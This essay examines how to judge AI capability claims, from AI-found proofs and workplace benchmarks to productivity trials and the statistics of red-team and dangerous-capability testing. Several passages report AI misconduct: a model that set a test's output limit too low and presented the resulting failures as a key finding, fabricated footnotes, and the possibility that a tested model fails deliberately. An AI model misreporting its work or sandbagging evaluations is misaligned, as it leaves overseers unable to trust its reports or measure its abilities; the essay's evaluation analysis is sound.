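A dated Lean file can show when somebody had a proof, but it doesn't record where the ideas came from. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly.

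If Buckmaster's suspicions were right, the theorem would still be proved, and OpenAI's system would still have done something remarkable. Quanta reports that the pair had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, so the agents couldn't have copied a finished solution from them. But OpenAI would have much weaker grounds for saying that its system found the approach independently.

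### Finding a solution in the library

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Weil deleted his post.

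GPT-5 was still useful in finding papers that an expert had missed. But finding a proof is a different ability from inventing one, and checking the proof in Lean doesn't show which the model did, because a proof from a forgotten paper compiles as well as a new one. It's hard to believe that a published solution to the Riemann hypothesis had gone unnoticed. For a more obscure problem, somebody needs to search the literature. Even if the search finds no complete solution, the model may have combined existing results that were already close to one.

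AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that were really open. Lean's website lists nine, announced in May 2026, that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus proved autonomously. In the same month, an AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, according to *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede. The 2025 episode no longer justifies doubting that AI can find new solutions, but it's still a good reason to check whether a solution is new.

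### What one success proves

Solving a famous open problem rules out several explanations that make ordinary test scores hard to interpret. The system can't have memorized the answer if nobody had one. It can't have guessed a proof with millions of lines, and the checks described above make it very unlikely that it cheated. One such success is also enough to refute the claim that no AI could ever produce a deep new proof.

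The success shows that this system, used in this way, can solve this problem, but not how often it would solve others. If a system solves the only problem it attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from 2.5% to 100%. If we don't know how many problems it attempted, we can't calculate an interval.

In its September effort, OpenAI started on all six open Millennium problems and solved one. One in six isn't a fair measure of its success rate, because OpenAI moved agents off the other five before they had finished. The October release is more informative. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special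 cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a rate of 45%, so the rate probably depends heavily on the choice of problems.

Costs also vary widely. Quanta reports an estimate of several million dollars for the September effort. Willison calculated that its 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the October results at $100 to $1,000 each. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000, which is still small compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

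The October results are also the best evidence of breadth, since they cover most areas of mathematics. Most are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by searching through many cases. The Riemann proof is a single result, but it draws on a great deal of modern number theory, so it too required broad knowledge.

A developer can make one success more convincing by naming the problem in advance. If an AI company tries hundreds of famous problems and announces the one it solves, that problem may have been unusually easy for AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named a proof of it as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He has a point, although Alpöge and Claude chose to pursue it only after some promising progress. The result surprised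 forecasters, who a week before the announcement still expected a proof around 2035.

### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede argue that the Riemann proof lacks what mathematicians want from a proof. In their view, a proof should be intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows such a proof can, in principle, check it without having to trust anyone, and can use its ideas to prove other things. Nobody can do this with 17 million lines of code. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

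One can accept all of this and still think the system is very good at proving theorems. The objection is about the proof's value to mathematicians, and a proof can be disappointing to read but extremely hard to find. McBurnett keeps the two issues apart. He hopes the result will convince people who still doubt that AI is good at mathematics, but he is more interested in how it will change what mathematicians do.

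The objection does count against the broader claim that AI can do everything a research mathematician does. Explaining proofs is part of that job, and a system could be much worse at explaining a proof than at finding one. Buckmaster said that the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him was the "most horrendous" he had ever read, and he apologized for publishing one paper that he described as "AI slop".

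People began using AI to make the Riemann proof easier to understand. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but the November 22 draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't fully prove. Claude and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account that lists the steps a reader still has to take on trust.

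## Do test results show an ability to do real work?

Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. Other jobs also combine tasks that a test can measure easily with tasks that it can't, so it takes several assumptions to get from "this model scores well on tasks like these" to "this model can do this job". Suppose a model gets 95% on an accountancy exam. A firm that wanted to give it an accountant's work would also need to know whether it would notice that a client had left out some invoices, write reports good enough to send to the client, and complete a whole audit without a serious mistake. Even an exam with excellent construct validity as a test of accounting knowledge might not show any of this.

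### Benchmarks made from real work

OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from jobs across the US economy, with the help of hundreds of experts. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Muted effects alone don't show that the score was misleading, because companies can take years to reorganize around a new tool. But the article also explains that benchmarks generally use "clean" tasks with a clear end, because researchers want to run the tests quickly, regularly and automatically. Employees often have to work out what a task is before starting it.

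Automatic grading can also miss bad work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D rendering by GPT-5.5 that a grader could recognize as fake only by opening the project and inspecting its geometry. An AI judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

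A high score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a model can produce what an expert would when the assignment is clear and self-contained. It is weaker evidence that an employer could give the model the rest of the expert's job.

### Epoch's employee standard

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own work and had people grade the results. In February 2026 Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tried three tasks. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of the site's predictions differed from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that Ho, after giving it about forty comments, would rather have rewritten from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of a finished article into a publishing site but made up the footnotes. Ho thought AI was worst at this last task, which is tedious and takes a person about two hours. He spent only 30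 to 60 minutes on each task, so a more skilled user might have got better results from the same models.

In October, Epoch ran a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. They had one attempt at each task, without human help. Graders scored the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely automate the task.

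The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job, because a model may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A reader who didn't check the setup would have been better off without the report. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

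Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

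A combined index can hide differences like this one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but on software it scored 164 to Fable's 167. An employer who needed programmers would have chosen the wrong model by looking at the total. Some of the 17-point gap in November could also be luck, which can easily affect the result of a test with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the design used in October.

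Epoch's result is strong evidence against the claim that these models could take over its researchers' work unsupervised, but it doesn't show that they can't do any of it. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator removes tasks as soon as models master them, the remaining tasks will always make the models look incapable. Other employers may also have lower or different standards.

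### OpenAI's research tasks

A company can also count how often AI completes the work that its staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

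The average therefore depends on which tasks people hand over. If agents did only these two kinds of work, and 39% of their tasks were monitoring, they would succeed 46% of the time. If monitoring rose to 60% of the tasks, the success rate would rise to 57% even if the agents did not improve. Researchers probably learn which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the rate, but they may also trust a better agent with harder tasks, which would lower it. Repeating a test on a fixed set of tasks would separate these effects from a real improvement.

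These figures are still better evidence about work at OpenAI than a benchmark score, because the tasks came from real research. They are weak evidence about other workplaces, because OpenAI's researchers know its models unusually well, and some use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Ten steps in a row

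Even a model that usually succeeds at short tasks may fail at a job made of many of them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the job. Its chance of completing ten steps is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

To complete the ten steps 90% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 99% of the time.

Checking and retrying can make up much of the difference. The next table assumes that a checker reviews each step before the model continues, never rejects good work, and lets the model try again when it finds a mistake.

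| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 90% | 35% |
| Checker finds half the mistakes, one retry | 94.5% | 57% |
| Checker finds every mistake, one retry | 99% | 90% |
| Checker finds every mistake, two retries | 99.9% | 99% |

The table also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that fails at a task once is often bad at that task. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on one benchmark 88.0% of the time in one attempt and 99.2% of the time within four. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99.98%, so the actual failure rate after four attempts was nearly 40 times the expected rate. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks that used Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It passed 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20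 of the tasks at least once, so three of its five failures were on the one task it never solved.

Dependence between steps can also help a model. If its mistakes all fell in one job out of ten, it would get at least 90% of steps right on average, but it would complete 90% of the jobs rather than 35%. So researchers have to measure a model's success rate on long jobs, because they can't work it out from its success rate on short steps alone.

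Retries help only if someone or something notices the mistakes. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked briefs written by an AI drafter with a 30% error rate. When the experimenters told them the true rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the experimenters said the rate was 3%, the reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers who looked up a line that exposed the mistake always corrected it. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per brief, but the experimenters counted each wrong figure as a loss of 600 minutes, which averaged 135 minutes per brief.

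An overstated capability claim can make a system less reliable in use, because people stop checking its work. *Counting the Bandages* recommends checking about $3/q$ examples and finding no errors before saying that a kind of task needs no review, where $q$ is the highest acceptable error rate. A system with error rate $q$ would complete $n$ independent tasks without an error with probability $(1-q)^n$, which is about 5% when $n$ is $3/q$. For an error rate of 2%, that means 150 correct results in a row. Having the model check its own work may not be enough, since the models in Epoch's November test rated their own output above better work by people.

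### A trial of experienced programmers

Most people who use AI at work don't hand over whole jobs, so an employer may care more about uplift, which is how much better a person does with a model than without one. The best way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, which researchers also use for dangerous abilities. METR, the independent evaluator, ran one on programming from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most an hour or two long. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. If the developers had decided for themselves, they might have used AI on the easiest tasks, which would have made AI look faster than it was.

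Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had cut the time by 20% (Dubach, 2026). The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code very well, so it is little evidence about current models. The gap between perceived and measured speed is a more lasting reason for caution, because people still commonly judge AI tools by how much time they seem to save.

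METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the true effect.

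The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those in the trial said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for two tasks out of eight, all equally long, and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 12.5% of the total time. If a developer holds back one of the two tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 7%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

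*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks pulled the estimate down, though nobody knows by how much. METR is considering other designs. It could assign the tasks itself, but then the developers would no longer be doing their own work. It could also randomize by developer instead of by task, but then even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to join.

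### More code and more software

Workplace records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to be included. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues usually review before it is merged. The researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

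The company reached its goal in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level in the estimate with the strictest controls. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was largest in newer parts of the code and almost zero in the oldest. That might help explain why AI slowed down METR's first group, who worked on established projects. However, METR's second trial included less mature projects and found no larger gain among the new developers.

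With this increase, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality held up, but that figure doesn't include flaws nobody has noticed. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and knew which number their bosses were watching. He and colleagues consider the results strong evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests, but they can't determine the exact size of the effect. They expect a smaller effect at other companies because this one was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit its use.

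More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software, because writing code is only part of making it. Dubach puts it at 25% to 35% of the work. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes it three times as fast. The project then takes 80% as long, so a team can finish only 25% more projects. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could finish only about 43% more until it also sped up design, testing and review. More releases may not lead to more downloads either, because downloads depend on how much software people want.

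### How one model could produce all these results

A high benchmark score and a disappointing field study contradict each other only if they concern the same tasks, standards, people and outcomes. A model that gets each part of a software feature right 90% of the time would score 90% on a benchmark that tests the parts separately. But if an employer needs all five parts of a feature to be right, only 59% of the model's features would be usable without changes. A trial might also find no time saved, because a programmer who knows the code well may take as long to check the model's work as to write the feature. And if every release has to wait for one overworked reviewer, a company may release nothing extra even when its programmers produce more code.

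A developer could therefore honestly advertise the 90%, and a critic could honestly cite the trial, but it would be wrong to conclude either that the model can replace a programmer or that it can't program. Mollick (2026) avoids both mistakes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but he explicitly excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

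### Does field evidence arrive too late?

Developers can reply that by the time a field study is finished, few people still use the models it describes. This is largely true of the studies of programmers. METR reported in February 2026 on a trial that had begun the previous August, and the records in He and colleagues' study end in April 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's success rate on its research tasks doubled between March and October, though a change in the tasks could explain part of the increase. Citing METR's 19% slowdown as a fact about today's models repeats the mistake Bowman found in papers about BERT.

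The reply is weaker against Epoch's test, which covered Claude Fable 5.2 in the month it launched. Expert grading can be nearly as current as a benchmark if someone pays for it. A better model also won't remove every obstacle that the field studies found. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI users' gains were not clearly larger after any of three major model releases. The researchers couldn't see which model each developer was using, so this is only weak evidence that the better models didn't help. But a shortage of reviewers will probably get worse if a new model writes code faster.

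The fact that old evidence is out of date also doesn't support a claim about a new model. If the last trial no longer applies, we have to estimate the new model's effect from trends and its test results, and the estimate will be uncertain. The developer can best reduce that uncertainty because it has the model first. It could give the model to several employers a month before release, have them grade it on work they had recently paid people to do, and publish the failures along with the successes.

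## Who must prove what when the ability would be dangerous?

An employer who overestimates what a model can do at work may lose some money, but can go back to using human workers. A developer that underestimates how much its model could help someone build a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk." Because some mistakes are much worse than others, it can make sense to demand different amounts of evidence for two claims about the same model.

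### What each mistake costs

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In his view, how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

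Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to others. But Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that the consequences of error also matter earlier, when scientists choose their methods and classify ambiguous data. In research on the chemical dioxin, for instance, pathologists disagreed about which rats had developed liver tumors. An AI evaluator who must decide whether a half-correct answer counts as a success faces a similar choice, which affects the probability the evaluator reports.

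A simple rule for the decision itself follows from comparing expected costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability. A false alarm means taking precautions against an ability the model lacks, at a cost of $C_F$. A miss means taking no precautions against an ability it has, at a cost of $C_M$. If the precautions would prevent the harm, taking them has an expected extra cost of $(1-p)C_F$ and not taking them has an expected cost of $pC_M$. A developer should therefore act as if the ability is present when $pC_M > (1-p)C_F$, which is the same as

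$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing a dangerous ability is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for taking precautions is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, chance that the model has the ability. The developer should therefore take precautions unless it is at least 99% sure that the model lacks the ability.

For an advertised ability, unlike a dangerous one, wrongly accepting the claim usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Suppose a clinic is considering a model that supposedly reads X-rays, and wrongly accepting this claim would do nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. The clinic should rely on the model only if the probability that it has the ability is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has expert-level skill in biology can therefore refuse to pay for that skill and insist on safeguards against its misuse without contradicting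 themselves.

How likely a dangerous ability must be to justify a precaution also depends on the precaution. Suppose that taking no precaution when a model has the ability does 99 units of harm. If needlessly filtering some answers does 1 unit of harm, the filter is justified when the probability that the model has the ability is above 1%. If needlessly canceling the release does 25 units, canceling is justified only when that probability is above about 20%.

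The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, but most victims of a miss would be other people. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss, its threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%. This is a good reason not to let developers set the standard alone, even if they are honest about their results.

A low threshold can require a lot of evidence. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability and needs to lower that estimate to 1%. It needs results that are 11 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. If the model fails a test that a capable model would pass 80% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to 2.4%. A second, independent failure would bring it to about 0.5%.

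### Making developers prove safety

In some evaluations, outside testers look for danger, and everyone treats the model as safe if they find none. In *Shifting the burden of proof*, Akash Wasil argues that developers should instead have to show that their models are safe, and that a government body, or one it approves, should review the evidence. He thinks permanently losing humanity's control over its future, the worst outcome, would be much worse than getting the benefits of safe AI years or decades late. Testers may also never be able to detect every danger, and developers have more money, expertise and access than they do. He compares his proposal to the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that companies test a drug before selling it.

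A developer can't prove with certainty that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is always another prompt to try. But drug companies don't prove that a drug will never harm anyone, and a regulator could similarly require evidence that the probability of a dangerous ability is below a stated threshold. Wasil's proposal needs some standard like this, and he admits that nobody yet had a concrete account of what evidence would be enough. Without one, the developer can't know what to produce, and a demand for proof could become a ban that nobody had openly proposed.

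Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and stop development if they can't justify them. To conclude that a model isn't dangerous because it failed some tests, a developer has to assume that the testers thought of every important way it could cause harm, that a model that can't do the test tasks also can't do the dangerous ones, and that the testers drew out the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can imagine what other people might try, but they see no way yet to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find methods that no human has considered.

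A drug also differs from a general-purpose model in ways that weaken Wasil's comparison. A drug has a specified use and dose, while a model has millions of uses, and some of its users, unlike patients, search for ways to make it more harmful. Critics of drug regulation also argue that some patients die waiting for drugs that work. Delaying a useful model could do similar harm, which the threshold rule includes in the harm of a false alarm. These points suggest asking developers for evidence about particular dangers rather than for proof that a model is safe in general, but they don't favor leaving the burden on outside testers.

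### Claude Opus 4 and the rules since

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards that made the model harder to steal and blocked some requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy required these safeguards for models above a capability threshold. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was above the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time without these safeguards because it judged that Sonnet was below the threshold. Two months later OpenAI also took precautions with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

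These decisions reversed the usual burden of proof for a capability claim. If Anthropic had advertised Opus 4 as able to help with weapons research, critics could reasonably have asked for evidence. But Anthropic could decide on safeguards simply because the evidence against the ability was weak. The precautions were also a fairly small burden compared with canceling the release.

According to the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also says the company keeps very strong biological safeguards because it has seen concerning results in trials and has blocked apparent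 attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic still has to make a case for safety, but it no longer has to stop if it fails to make one. Without that consequence, much of the burden of proof is gone, however detailed the reports become.

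Other companies have made related promises. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and that Google tracks whether its models help with serious cyberattacks. But the companies use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, so a reader can't tell whether a model that passed one company's tests would pass another's.

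### How many failures show that an ability is rare

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of $n$ independent trials. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the trials leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An employer can use the same calculation to work out how many correct results to see before dropping human review.

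| Trials without a success | Highest success rate still open |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Twenty failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of one in seven. Even a rate of 1% could matter, because someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. That person would still need to recognize which attempt had worked, which may be hard for a novice.

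*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers statistical tests for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They reanalyzed published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing ability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. For example, if a policy requires a success rate below 1%, a test with 100 trials can't show that a model complies, even if the model fails every time.

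More trials also make a model less likely to fail the test because of a single lucky success. A developer can exclude a success rate of 1% with 299 trials if none succeed, or with 473 if one does. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, well below that limit, has a 26% chance of failing the 299-trial test, where any success means failure. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose checking the evidence as it comes in and stopping once it is strong enough, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

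Their method assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the limit until the data show otherwise. Most experiments instead assume that there is no effect. In such an experiment, a small sample makes a danger harder to detect, and a careless reader may take "no significant difference" to mean that the model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

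This choice of default also explains why two pieces of advice appear to conflict. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for testing several abilities at once, while Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks. A correction makes the default harder to reject, so it makes it harder to raise an alarm if the model is presumed harmless, and harder to declare the model safe if it is presumed dangerous. In the second case, a simple correction for ten abilities would raise the number of clean trials needed to exclude a 1% rate from 299 to 528 per ability.

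### What red-team tests can prove

In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur (2026) asks how much finding no harmful output should change someone's beliefs, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The answer depends on how common the harm would be if the model were unsafe.

Suppose we want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or only 0.5%. The AdvBench benchmark has 520 prompts, so a model with the 1% rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers. If the model gives none, that favors the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, a model with either rate would usually give no harmful answers, and a clean result would favor the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. So a benchmark that provides good evidence about common harms can provide almost none about rare ones.

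Kaur combines this calculation with the harm each kind of error would do. A regulator who starts at even odds that the model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a clean result that favors safety by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. For rare harms, a larger benchmark may therefore be a waste of money, and the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

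Kaur also argues that a test with no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true in the 1% example, but partly because one harmful answer in 520 is far fewer than the expected five, so it also favors the safer of the two hypotheses. It would be strange to call that weak evidence of danger. A reproduced failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, while a test with no failures can't prove that it can't. If a single harmful output could be catastrophic, whether the model can produce one at all may be the more important question.

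The number of prompts can also overstate how much testing took place. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, by a standard correction. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the previous response, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. A second trial would have to start again with a different expert or a fresh random seed, without any knowledge of the first.

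Skilled attempts can be far more informative than prompts from a list. Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of models that have an ability and appear to succeed against 10% of those that don't. The team would then be nine times as likely to fail against a model without the ability as against one with it. Kaur estimates that matching the evidence from one such failure would take roughly 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if a team reported success against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence. The team should therefore try its methods on a model known to have the ability and on one known to lack it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to have the ability but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

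Sometimes it isn't even clear what a published number counts. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that Claude 2, a 2023 model, gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, but it didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The result gives a useful estimate of the share of prompts that can produce a bad response, between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not of how often a user would receive a harmful one.

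### When better testers get better results

All of these bounds apply only to the way the model was tested. If a model fails 299 times in a basic harness, we can be fairly confident that its success rate in that harness is below 1%, but we can't infer its success rate in a better one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes successful tests as setting a lower bound on a model's abilities. Developers know that their safeguards have to cover at least the abilities shown in those tests, but not how much more they have to cover.

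Two testers can get very different scores from the same model. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's next model scored only 0.24 in Anthropic's own tests, so the gap between the testers was about ten times the gap between the models. Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap may come from differences in measurement rather than elicitation. Even so, a reader who saw only the lower score would have been misled about what the model could do.

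A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it gave the model several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. A single attempt is the right measure for some products, but a person trying to misuse a model can usually try again.

Testers can partly make up for this uncertainty by giving themselves advantages that an attacker wouldn't have. Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting testers retrain the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If well-equipped testers still fail, most attackers probably will too. Their failure is much less reassuring if someone steals the model, or if a new harness becomes available after release.

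*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, recommends a large margin for this reason. Its example is GPT-2, a 2019 model so limited that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model that narrowly fails a test of dangerous ability has no such margin, because modestly better tools around it could be enough for it to pass. A model that recognizes it is being tested may also fail deliberately, and then even excellent tools and many attempts may not reveal what it can do.

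### Measuring uplift for dangerous tasks

A model may know a lot about a dangerous subject without giving people much help beyond what they could find online. To measure that extra help, researchers can run randomized trials on safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. OpenAI published one in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 didn't refuse risky questions.

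The experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.25 points higher than the students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild improvement, and acknowledged that the study was too small to be conclusive.

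With 25 people in each arm, a trial like this has a 95% chance of detecting an effect of about one standard deviation. It would need about 105 people in each arm to have the same chance of detecting an effect half that size. The result was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference, and it is no evidence about the models of 2026. Amodei's remark about "concerning results" suggests that later trials found more of an effect, although a company's summary of its own trials is hard to assess.

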